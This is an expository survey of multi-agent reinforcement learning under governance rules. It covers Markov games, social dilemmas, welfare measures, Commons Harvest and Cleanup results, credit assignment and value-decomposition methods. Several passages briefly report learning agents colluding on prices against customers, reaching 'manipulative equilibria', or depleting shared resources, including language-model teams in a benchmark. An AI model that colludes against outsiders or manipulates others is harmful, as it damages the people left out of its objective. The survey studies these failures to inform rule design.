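# Multi-agent reinforcement learning under governance constraints: coordination, cooperation and predictability

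## Learning agents, shared environments and rules set from outside

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent can be a warehouse robot, a program that sets prices, a trading system or an assistant built on a language model. A single agent learns in a loop. It observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Over many rounds, the agent adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes) to increase its return, the sum of its future rewards. Future rewards are usually discounted, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

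A second learner makes the problem much more complicated because each agent's results now depend on what the other does, and the other's behavior keeps changing as it learns. The agents may fail to coordinate, exhaust a resource they all need, profit at the expense of outsiders, or never settle into a stable pattern. Whoever runs or oversees the group, such as a platform, regulator or developer, can respond by setting rules, and then has to judge whether they work. Setting the rules and judging them both require an exact description of the situation.

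### The Markov game

The standard description of agents in a shared environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out its parts, which are easier to follow with an example, such as several fishing boats on one lake.

- **Agents**: the boats, numbered 1 to n.
- **States**: whatever about the environment matters for what comes next. On the lake, this is the stock of fish.
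- **Actions**: each agent has its own set, such as how many nets to put out. One choice from every agent, all made at the same moment, makes up a joint action.
- **Transitions**: the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action. These describe how the stock shrinks and regrows.
- **Rewards**: one function per agent, which may depend on everybody's actions. A boat's reward is its profit.

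A discount factor γ and a starting state complete the model. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action. The model reduces to a Markov decision process, the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning, when there is one agent, and to a table of payoffs when there is one state and one round.

The crew of a real fishing boat cannot count the fish, so part of the state is hidden from them. To represent this, the model adds a set of possible observations for each agent and the probability of each combination of observations. Each agent's policy must then rely on that agent's own history of observations and actions. Garrido-Merchán explains why this is harder with more than one agent. A lone agent can reduce its history to a set of probabilities over the hidden states and be no worse off, but an agent with a partner must also predict the partner's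 actions, which depend on things only the partner has seen.

### Why the single-agent guarantee fails

Q-learning is one of the simplest learning methods, and it shows clearly what breaks. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then updates one entry:

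Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

The bracket contains the new evidence, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards this sum. If the old entry is 1, the reward is 3, the best next entry is 2, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the bracket equals 4.8 and the entry rises from 1 to 1.38.

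Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these entries converge to the correct values with probability 1. The proof assumes that the environment is a finite Markov decision process with bounded rewards, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the learning rates shrink at the right speed (their sum is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite). It also assumes that the agent stores its estimates in a look-up table. Most modern systems use a neural network instead, so this guarantee does not apply to them even when there is only one agent.

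An independent learner runs Q-learning on its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This is sound if the others hold their policies fixed. Garrido-Merchán shows that averaging their actions into the transitions and rewards then gives an ordinary Markov decision process, whose solution is the agent's best response to them. If the others are also learning, the probabilities in that average change, and so do the correct Q-values. This problem, called non-stationarity, also makes the agent's stored experience outdated, because it came from a joint policy that the agents no longer follow.

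How much this matters depends on the game. In the stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together earn 4 each, a hunter who tries it alone earns 1, and a hunter who goes after a hare earns 3 regardless. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, which is more than 3 only when p exceeds two thirds. The better choice therefore changes each time the partner's learning moves p across two thirds.

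Oesterle (2024), in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, reports that no known reinforcement learning algorithm converges in every non-stationary environment. This does not mean that learning will fail to converge in a given environment. Independent learners provably converge in some classes of game, but cycle in others.

### Equilibrium and social welfare

If learning converges, the natural outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one, provided agents may randomise. An equilibrium is stable in this sense but need not be good for any of the agents. Social welfare, usually the sum of all the agents' rewards, is a separate measure of how good an outcome is for them.

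The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case in which individual and collective interests conflict. Two agents choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The row agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is better by 1 either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Its welfare is 2, the lowest in the table, compared with 3 for each of the two mixed cells and 4 for mutual cooperation.

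Better learning does not help here. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 1 + 2p for defecting. Both values change as the partner learns, but defecting is always better by 1, so an agent that estimates both accurately will defect. A group can therefore handle non-stationarity perfectly and still end up in mutual defection, the outcome with the lowest total payoff.

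In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate. Oesterle argues that agents who choose only once, and simultaneously, cannot escape the dilemma by themselves, because they can neither credibly threaten punishment in later rounds nor agree on cooperation and enforce it. One can object that most real agents do meet again, and that people have invented contracts, reputations and courts to secure cooperation. Oesterle accepts that people often manage it, but adds that in many domains they have failed despite decades of effort. The case for outside rules therefore looks strongest where encounters are brief or anonymous, and weaker where agents will deal with each other for a long time.

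### Where a rule-maker can intervene

A governance constraint is a rule, set from outside the agents, on what they may do, see, earn or learn. Oesterle separates the objective of governance (which states of the system the rule-maker wants) from the mechanism (how the rule-maker tries to bring them about). Keeping a fish stock above some level is an objective, and quotas and licence fees are two mechanisms for it. The distinction helps explain failures, because a quota that everyone obeys can still fail if the rule-maker picked the wrong objective. Social welfare is a common objective, but any ranking of the system's states can serve as one.

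Mechanisms can also be static or dynamic. Under a static mechanism, the rule-maker fixes the rules in advance and keeps them even if the agents learn to work around them. A dynamic mechanism changes in response to what the agents have done or to a forecast of what they will do. However, a rule-maker that learns adds another learner to the system. Oesterle treats the general problem of learning the best governance policy as equivalent to reinforcement learning in a non-stationary environment, and does not expect an efficient solution to it.

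There are four main places to intervene, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how differently they work.

The rule-maker can restrict actions. If it blocks defection, only the 2, 2 cell remains. The rule-maker needs the power to block an action and enough knowledge to block the right one, but it doesn't need access to the agents' inner workings.

The rule-maker can change rewards. A fine of more than 1 on defection makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. Oesterle objects that this approach assumes agents respond to rewards in comparable ways and that the rule-maker can keep increasing the incentives until behaviour changes. Agents that anticipate the policy may also exploit it.

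Changing what agents observe has no effect in this table, because defection has the higher payoff whatever an agent believes about its partner. In the stag hunt it could be enough on its own, because both hunters will hunt stag if each has good evidence that the other will do so with probability above two thirds.

Last, the rule-maker can change how the agents learn or what they can do. A developer who trains both agents could have each maximise the sum of the two rewards. Switching from defection to cooperation always raises that sum by 1, so the dilemma disappears. But this requires control over the agents' policies, which a regulator of other people's software rarely has.

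Oesterle's own list of intervention points inside the game also includes transitions, for example restocking the lake. He considers interventions on transitions and observations somewhat artificial, with little practical use. That seems too dismissive of interventions on observations, because an online marketplace decides every day what each seller can see about the others.

Rules can also enter the model as limits on cost instead of bans. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) uses a constrained Markov game, which adds a cost function and a limit d to a standard Markov game. The agents seek a high return while keeping their expected cost within d. This matters to a rule-maker because the average can stay within the limit while single episodes go far over it. That may be acceptable for energy use, but it is a poor way to regulate collisions.

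### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

Coordination, cooperation and predictability are often confused, and a rule that is right for one can be wrong for another. Coordination means choosing actions that fit together. Agents need it because the outcome of one agent's actions can depend on what the others do (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*). It need not involve conflict. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to pass on opposite sides and only have to settle which side each takes. Cooperation means acting for the group's benefit at some cost to oneself, as in the top left cell of the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gives up the extra payoff of 1 it could have had.

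Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group. Suppose the two agents in the table are shops, where "cooperate" means keeping prices high and "defect" means undercutting. Mutual cooperation still gives the highest welfare in the table, but only because the table leaves out the customers. Here the rule-maker wants the shops to keep undercutting each other. Whether a rule "improves cooperation" or "raises social welfare" therefore depends on whose welfare is counted.

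Cooperation can also harm the agents who cooperate. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) describes simulations of networks of 80 agents influenced by a large language model. One regime only maximised cooperation. Another first removed policies that broke fixed rules, then weighed the rest against softer penalties. The unconstrained regime produced what the paper calls "manipulative equilibria", and the paper concludes that cooperation is not desirable in itself without governance. The set-up favours that result, because the experimenters designed 70% of the candidate policies to break the rules and used a score that penalises cooperation obtained by manipulation. The study is decent evidence that a system designed only to maximise cooperation can produce manipulation, but little evidence of how often it would.

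### Four questions inside "is it predictable?"

A group of learning agents may be called predictable in any of four senses, and being predictable in one does not imply being predictable in another.

They may be asking whether learning will converge during training. A flat reward curve is weak evidence that it has, because policies can keep cycling while the reward barely changes.

Predictability may also refer to how random the trained behaviour is. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Even if learning converges to this equilibrium, each player's next move remains unpredictable.

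A third meaning concerns new partners. When agents train together, their results depend on the pairing, and Garrido-Merchán uses a small two-state game to show how misleading those results can be. One fixed pair of policies earns the first agent a return of 6.71, although the most it could guarantee itself against a capable opponent is 4.74. The same payoffs imply that its return would drop to −1.26 against an opponent that fully exploited its current policy, which no one could tell from the logs of the original pairing.

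Finally, testing each agent separately may not be enough to predict how the group will behave. In the stag hunt, for example, both agents hunting stag is an equilibrium worth 4 each, and both hunting hare is an equilibrium worth 3 each. An auditor could correctly find that each agent hunts stag with stag hunters and hare with hare hunters, but still could not say which equilibrium the pair will reach, because that depends on where the two started and how much each explored while learning.

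## Identifying the problem the agents face

A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma can look identical from outside, because in both of them two agents may fail to cooperate, but better information can fix only the stag hunt. A rule-maker therefore has to find out which problem the agents have before choosing a rule. There is a fairly simple procedure for this:

1. List the agents, and everyone outside the group whom their actions affect.
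2. Decide what counts as cooperating. Then estimate what an agent earns by cooperating, and by defecting, when none of the others cooperate, when one does, and so on.
3. At each of these points, check whether an agent would gain by switching alone.
4. Classify the case, with the outsiders' gains and losses included.

A Schelling diagram plots an agent's payoffs for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who described it in 1973.

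### A public-goods example

Four agents hold 1 unit each. Each can keep its unit or put it into a fund, which doubles the contributions and pays every agent a quarter of the result. If k of the other three contribute, an agent gets (k + 1)/2 by contributing and 1 + k/2 by keeping its unit.

| Others who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
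| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

In every row, an agent gets 0.5 more by keeping its unit than by contributing it, because a contributed unit returns only 2/4 to its owner. If all four contribute, each gets 2, for a total of 8. If one defects, it gets 2.5 and the other three get 1.5 each, for a total of 7. If all four defect, each gets 1, for a total of 4. This last outcome is the only equilibrium, and it has the lowest total.

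With n agents and a multiplier r, each contributed unit returns r/n to its contributor, so the dilemma exists when r is between 1 and n. A fund that multiplies contributions by 3.5 creates a dilemma for four agents but not for three. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) uses the same payoff rule on a grid where each agent belongs to five overlapping groups of five, so the dilemma exists for any multiplier between 1 and 5.

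### Classifying the case

| Problem | Sign | What a rule has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | Several patterns are stable, and nobody gains by leaving one alone | Pick a pattern and make it known |
| Social dilemma | Defecting pays, yet all do better if all cooperate | Block defection or make it cost more |
| Conflict | One agent's gain is another's loss | Limit the harm or divide what is at stake |
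| Potential collusion | The agents gain by cooperating, and outsiders lose | Keep the agents competing |

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts its case studies under headings that include miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Separating social dilemmas from other conflicts is useful because a good rule can leave every agent in a dilemma better off, which no rule can do in matching pennies.

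Collusion is easy to miss because the diagram and the payoff table for the two shops both leave out the customers. If the four agents are sellers who "contribute" by holding back stock, each contribution raises the sellers' total payoff by 1. If it also lowers the customers' total by more than 1, the rule-maker should want the sellers to keep defecting. The best-known case involves software that sets prices.

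### Measuring how bad the problem is

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses through self-interest. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss the agents could achieve together. A value of 1 means the group loses nothing through self-interest. For payoffs instead of losses, the ratio is the highest total the agents could achieve together divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, so the fund has a price of anarchy of 8/4 = 2.

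Adding 10 to every agent's payoff, whatever it does, lowers the ratio to 48/44, or about 1.09, without changing anyone's incentives. The ratio is also hard to compute because it requires finding both the best joint policy and the worst equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues call this intractable for games in general and have agents estimate a local version along the path their learning takes. Agents can't use this estimate to detect a bad equilibrium far from that path.

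*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how hard the dilemma is to remove. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. In the fund, contributing costs an agent 0.5 and gives 0.5 to each of the other three, so its gain after sharing is −0.5s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 − s. The agents can keep just under half of their own rewards and still want to contribute. A flat payment of 10 doesn't change this result, so the self-interest level is the safer number for comparing two systems.

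Total reward also doesn't show how the reward is divided among agents. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) warn in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the sum of rewards can produce "leader-follower" outcomes in which some agents get very little. They replace each agent's return x with x^(1−α)/(1 − α), or with ln x when α = 1, and add up the results. At α = 0 this is the ordinary sum, and as α grows the worst-off agent gets more weight. Returns of 5 and 1 score higher than returns of 2.5 and 2.5 at α = 0 (6 against 5) but lower at α = 1 (1.61 against 1.83). The rule-maker cannot determine the right α by experiment, so it is best to choose one before seeing the results.

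### When cooperating is a whole policy

In the fund, cooperating is a single move. A fishing boat cooperates through hundreds of decisions about where to go and when to stop, none of which is cooperative by itself. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore apply the labels to policies. Their sequential social dilemma is a Markov game with two separate sets of policies, one cooperating and one defecting. Let R be an agent's long-run return when both agents cooperate, P when both defect, S when it cooperates with a defector, and T when it defects against a cooperator. The returns must satisfy four conditions:

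- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma gives agents two motives to defect, greed and fear, while the stag hunt gives them only fear. An agent in the stag hunt defects because its partner might, and has no reason to once it trusts the partner. A definition of a dilemma that includes both games is therefore wider than the usual one, in which defecting is always the better choice, and a rule-maker should check which motives are present. Assurance can remove fear, but it makes greed worse, because an agent that is sure of its partner's cooperation can safely exploit that partner.

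The returns from cooperating and defecting are not apparent from the rules of a complicated game, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them by experiment. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can hit each other with a beam, and two hits remove the victim for a while. The agents learned independently, using Q-learning with neural networks. They learned to use the beam often when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less often when apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues labelled the aggressive policies as defecting and the peaceful ones as cooperating, paired them in every combination and averaged the returns. Most settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas.

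The labels are the weak point of this method. Aggressiveness is a matter of degree, so the experimenters had to choose cut-offs, and a different choice could give a different diagnosis.

The payoffs also don't reflect how hard each policy is to learn. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are close when one catches the prey. Like Gathering, Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas in some settings, but larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The likely reason is that the harder skill to learn is aiming the beam in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

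### Commons Harvest and Cleanup

Two games have become the standard tests for larger groups. Both now belong to Melting Pot, a widely used collection of multi-agent tests.

In Commons Harvest, apples regrow only if the agents leave some unpicked. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave agents a reward of 1 per apple. At each step, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch therefore stops the patch from regrowing for the rest of the episode.

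*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes Cleanup, a game that places five agents near an apple field and a river that fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up and eventually stop growing. Each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow, so the group earns nothing until an agent leaves the field to clean the river, and cleaning itself earns no reward. Cleanup is a public-goods dilemma, in which agents must give up individual reward to contribute, whereas Commons Harvest requires them to show restraint.

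An agent's own return is a poor guide to how such a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures:

- **Efficiency**: the group's total reward per time step.
- **Equality**: 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. One adds up the differences in return over all ordered pairs of agents and divides by 2N times the total return, where N is the number of agents. The lone defector in the fund gives 1 − 6/56, or about 0.89.
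- **Sustainability**: the average time at which agents collect their rewards. A low value means that they took everything early.
- **Peace**: the average number of agents in play, as opposed to serving a time-out after a rival's beam has hit them.

None of these is enough alone. When everybody defects in the fund, equality is a perfect 1.

Without governance, the learners in Commons Harvest went through three phases. For about 900 episodes they moved almost at random, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the map of apples. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as in the random phase. From about episode 1,500 they learned to hit rivals with a beam that removed them for 25 steps. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because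 fewer agents were harvesting at once.

Even after this recovery, the group earned less than it could have. The Schelling diagram for late training shows that agents who used the beam always earned more than those who did not, so the equilibrium is for everyone to use it. But the group's average return would have been highest if seven agents had abstained.

Later learners did no better when each pursued its own reward. Hughes and colleagues found that A3C, a standard learning method at the time, failed in both games. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a newer method, PPO, and reported returns of 0 in Cleanup and 67 in an open version of Commons Harvest. When all agents received the same reward, the returns were 970 and 420. Partial sharing raised the Cleanup return further, to 1,780, perhaps because an agent that keeps some reward of its own can more easily tell which of its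 actions led to reward.

Group size also matters. In experiments by Willis and colleagues, Commons Harvest held up with two to four learners and collapsed with five to seven. Each agent keeps the full value of the apples it picks but bears only its share of the damage, and that share shrinks as the group grows. A test with three agents could therefore miss a failure that occurs when the system runs with seven.

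Current language models have the same problem. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in versions of both games with hidden rules that the agents had to discover. Every team of five identical models eventually exhausted the apples in the harvest game, and in the cleaning game fewer and fewer agents did the work. In mixed teams, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean, to its own disadvantage, but could not save the apples, because its restraint left more for the others to take.

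The PPO agents also had different motives for defecting in the two games. In Commons Harvest the motive was fear that others would defect, since an agent got more reward by cooperating if everyone else cooperated. In Cleanup it was greed, since an agent got more reward by leaving the cleaning to others once enough of them were doing it. Assurance that others will cooperate could therefore help in Commons Harvest, but not in Cleanup.

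### How a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong rule

Hughes and colleagues tried two changes to the agents' rewards. One penalised an agent for earning more than the others, a crude form of guilt, and the other penalised it for earning less, a crude form of envy. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents took up regular cleaning, but helped only a little in Commons Harvest. Envy worked in Commons Harvest, because envious agents fined those who took too much, but did nothing useful in Cleanup. A rule-maker who knew only that both games were "social dilemmas" could not have told which penalty to use in each.

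An obvious rule, such as banning the beam to stop the fighting in the late phase of Commons Harvest, can backfire. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam, the agents used up the apples much sooner. The fighting was a symptom of overharvesting but also the only thing limiting it, so a ban would need to come with a limit on the harvest.

Correctly identifying a dilemma does not determine how large an incentive is needed to resolve it. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that a dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, not their values. In the fund, a fine of 0.6 for keeping one's unit is enough. If every payoff becomes ten times larger, the dilemma is the same but the fine must exceed 5. In their tests, an earlier method in which agents learn how much to reward each other produced high cooperation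 in a prisoner's dilemma but lost it when the experimenters rescaled the payoffs.

A subtler mistake can occur when agents differ from one another. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The first offender faces 0 to 3 years and the repeat offender 5 to 8. Each saves one year by defecting, whatever the other does. If the first offender cooperates and the repeat offender defects, the first offender serves 3 years and the repeat offender 5. A rule based only on the gap between their sentences would identify the first offender as the one taking advantage, when it is actually the repeat offender.

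The same thing happened in Commons Harvest when five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Under a penalty for unequal rewards, the low earners stopped moving. Under another method that aimed at equal rewards, they targeted the high earners with their beams, since removing a high earner narrows the gap. Demir and colleagues instead compared agents by where each stood within its own range, (current − lowest)/(highest − lowest), and adjusted how strongly the penalty applied to each type. After these changes, the targeting stopped. Their Schelling diagrams show each type's returns separately, which seems right for any mixed group.

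Their correction takes the original inequality as given, which is reasonable if one boat simply has a larger hold, but much less so if the rule-maker's aim was to reduce the inequality. The experimenters also set the penalty strength for each type by hand, so a regulator copying the method would have to know in advance which agents are advantaged and by how much.

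## Training agents that share one goal

When every agent receives the same reward, no agent can gain at another's expense, so there is no social dilemma. Shared rewards are common where one owner trains the whole group, as with warehouse robots. The agents can still settle on a poor joint policy, and two teams that each perform well may fail when an operator mixes their members.

### The climbing game

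Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same moment, and both receive the number in the resulting cell.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result, 11, requires both agents to choose action 1. Early in training, however, each agent explores more or less at random. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the agents learn from this. For the row agent, action 1 earns (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 on average, action 2 earns −5.7 and action 3 earns 1.7. The column agent's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore move towards action 3 and try action 1 together less and less often.

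They may then partly recover, as *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes. If the column agent nearly always plays 3, the row agent does better with action 2 (6 instead of 5), and the column agent then does better with action 2 as well (7 instead of 6). This equilibrium is hard to leave because the reward is −30 if only one agent switches to action 1. Against a partner who plays only actions 1 and 2, action 1 is better than action 2 only if the partner plays action 1 more than 37/78 of the time (about 47%).

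This trap is called relative overgeneralisation. Agents prefer an action that does tolerably with many partner actions to an action that does very well only with the right partner action. More data does not help, because each agent's average reward estimates are correct for the partner it has. An announcement such as "everyone play action 1" would solve the problem, since no agent would gain by ignoring it, but an agent learning from scratch cannot interpret the announcement.

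### Credit assignment

A shared reward doesn't show how much each agent contributed. If ten robots share one score, a robot that stood still gets as much as the robot that did most of the work. Working out each agent's contribution is called the credit assignment problem.

One remedy is the difference reward. The developer records the team's reward, recalculates it with one agent's action replaced by a default such as standing still, and gives that agent the difference:

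D_i(a) = u(a) − u(c_i, a_−i)

Here u is the team's reward, a is the joint action, c_i is agent i's default action and a_−i is the other agents' actions. The recalculation requires a simulator or a good model of the reward.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three agents that together produce a reward of 14. Without the first, the other two produce 8, so the first agent's difference reward is 6. The second agent also gets 6 and the third gets 3. These add up to 15 rather than 14 because the method counts part of the gain from working together more than once. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. It gives 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14. But calculating it exactly requires the reward of every subset of the team, and a team of 20 has over a million subsets.

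The counterfactual baseline, which a 2018 method called COMA introduced, replaces the fixed default with an average over the agent's own possible actions:

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ over b of π_i(b | h_i) · Q(s, (b, a_−i))

Q is a learned estimate of the team's return, and π_i(b | h_i) is the probability that agent i chooses action b after history h_i. Suppose the row agent in the climbing game plays at random and both agents choose action 1. The baseline is −6.3, so the row agent's credit is 11 + 6.3 = 17.3, which strongly reinforces action 1. The credit for action 1 would have been −22.3 if the column agent had chosen action 2, and −3.7 if it had chosen action 3. Averaged over the column agent's three actions, the credit for action 1 is −2.9, compared with 5.1 for action 3, so the row agent still learns to play action 3.

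Both remedies subtract a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own choice in that round. This reduces noise without changing which action is best against a given partner. Garrido-Merchán proves that difference rewards leave the pure equilibria (those in which no agent randomises) unchanged. This is reassuring for whoever sets the rewards, but it also means that better credit assignment cannot get agents out of the climbing game's trap.

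### Centralised training with decentralised execution

During training in a simulator, a developer can record the simulator's true state and what each agent observes and does, but a deployed agent often has only its own observations. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses the extra information only during training. Each agent has an actor, a neural network that chooses actions from that agent's own history. A critic estimates the team's return from all the agents' histories and actions, and sometimes the true state. Training makes each actor more likely to choose actions for which the critic estimates a high return. The developer then discards the critic and deploys the actors.

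Lyu and colleagues proved that, if the critics are accurate, a central critic based on the agents' histories gives each actor the same expected update as a separate critic for each agent. Many researchers had assumed that a better-informed critic would teach agents to coordinate. In the climbing game, the central critic learns the whole payoff table, including the payoff of 11, but each actor's update still averages over the partner's actions. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of critic led the agents to action 3, while a central controller that chose both actions found the payoff of 11.

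Lyu and colleagues also proved that a central critic makes the updates at least as noisy as separate critics do. A critic that takes in only the true state can be worse still. It already has the information hidden from the actors, so it assigns no value to gathering it and can push them in the wrong direction when they need to. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the histories.

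These proofs don't rule out that central critics help in practice, since a central critic may be easier to train until it is accurate. The evidence is mixed. Barde (2023), in *Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found that the centralised methods of the time were no better than decentralised ones at finding the best team strategies in several tasks with shared rewards.

### Value decomposition

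Another approach is to learn the value of joint actions, as Q-learning does for a single agent's actions, but there can be too many joint actions to learn each value separately. Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10, or almost 10 million. Value decomposition gives each agent a small value function, Q_i, and combines these into a team value, Q_tot, which the developer trains on the team's reward. The aim is that when each agent picks the action with its highest Q_i, the resulting joint action has the highest Q_tot, so the agents can act separately without lowering the team value.

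Value decomposition networks (VDN) simply add the agents' values:

Q_tot = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

QMIX combines them with a mixing network f_s, which can vary with the state s but must be monotonic:

Q_tot = f_s(Q_1, …, Q_n), with ∂f_s/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

Since raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value, each agent can safely choose its own highest value.

However, these methods can't represent every task. A sum can represent a task only if the gain from switching between two of an agent's actions is the same whatever the others do. Monotonic mixing allows the size of that gain to vary, but not its direction. In the climbing game, the column agent's action 1 is its best choice when the row agent plays 1 and its worst when the row agent plays 2, so neither method can represent the game's payoff table.

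The error can be large. When all nine joint actions in the climbing game are weighted equally, the best-fitting sum gives the best joint action a value of −9.2 instead of 11 and joint action (3, 3) a value of 8.8 instead of 5, so the agents choose (3, 3). *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar failure with neural networks in a larger version of the game, where one decomposition gave the best joint action a large negative value. A network that learned the values of all joint actions directly also failed, because there were too many to learn in the time available.

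Wrong value estimates don't always lead to wrong choices. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-by-two table that monotonic mixing cannot represent, with 8 and 0 for matching actions and −12 for the other two cells. The best-fitting sum of per-agent values is off by 8 in every cell, but it still ranks the best cell first. It is therefore worth comparing the method with a central planner on a small version of the task before rejecting the method.

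### Multi-agent PPO

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts a policy directly. It makes actions that did better than expected more likely, but only by a limited amount per update. If A is an action's advantage (how much better than expected it did) and ρ is its new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, there is nothing more to gain once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely. Small steps also help when several agents learn at once, because each agent's partners change more slowly.

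Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives the agents a central critic, while independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent its own. Both can handle continuous actions, such as steering angles, and neither restricts which team values the agents can learn or guarantees the best equilibrium. *TABX* (2026), a study built around a battle simulator, found that both performed strongly in most scenarios and that IPPO outperformed MAPPO in three. This fits the proof that a central critic has no built-in advantage.

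Optimism can get PPO out of the trap. An optimistic learner gives less weight to outcomes that are worse than expected, because a partner's exploration may have caused them. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an optimistic version of MAPPO earned 275 over 25 rounds of the climbing game, or 11 a round, while the other methods earned between 150 and 175. But optimism can mislead a learner when bad outcomes have nothing to do with its partner. An optimistic delivery robot that blamed every collision on its partners' exploration would underestimate how slippery the floor is.

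### What the benchmarks measure

For years the main test of these methods was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released in 2019, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle and sees only its surroundings. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes how the test became less informative. By 2021 the best published win rates were close to 100% on most of the popular maps. In a re-analysis of six maps, QMIX's lead over VDN disappeared, and the developers of the successor, SMACv2, found that policies could win many of the original battles while ignoring what they observed. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that SMACv2 randomises the units and their starting positions, which makes memorising a battle much less useful.

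The problem goes beyond StarCraft. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. Agents needed memory to reach high returns in only 43% of the scenarios. Much of the coordination was between actions taken at the same moment, and agents showed little sign of responding to what their partners had done earlier. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that agents can deal with hidden information or adapt to each other.

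Team return can also hide how the agents achieved a result. *Coordination Matters* (2026) increased the number of agents on a small grid from three to five. Throughput rose under QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO, but so did the rates of conflict and forced idling.

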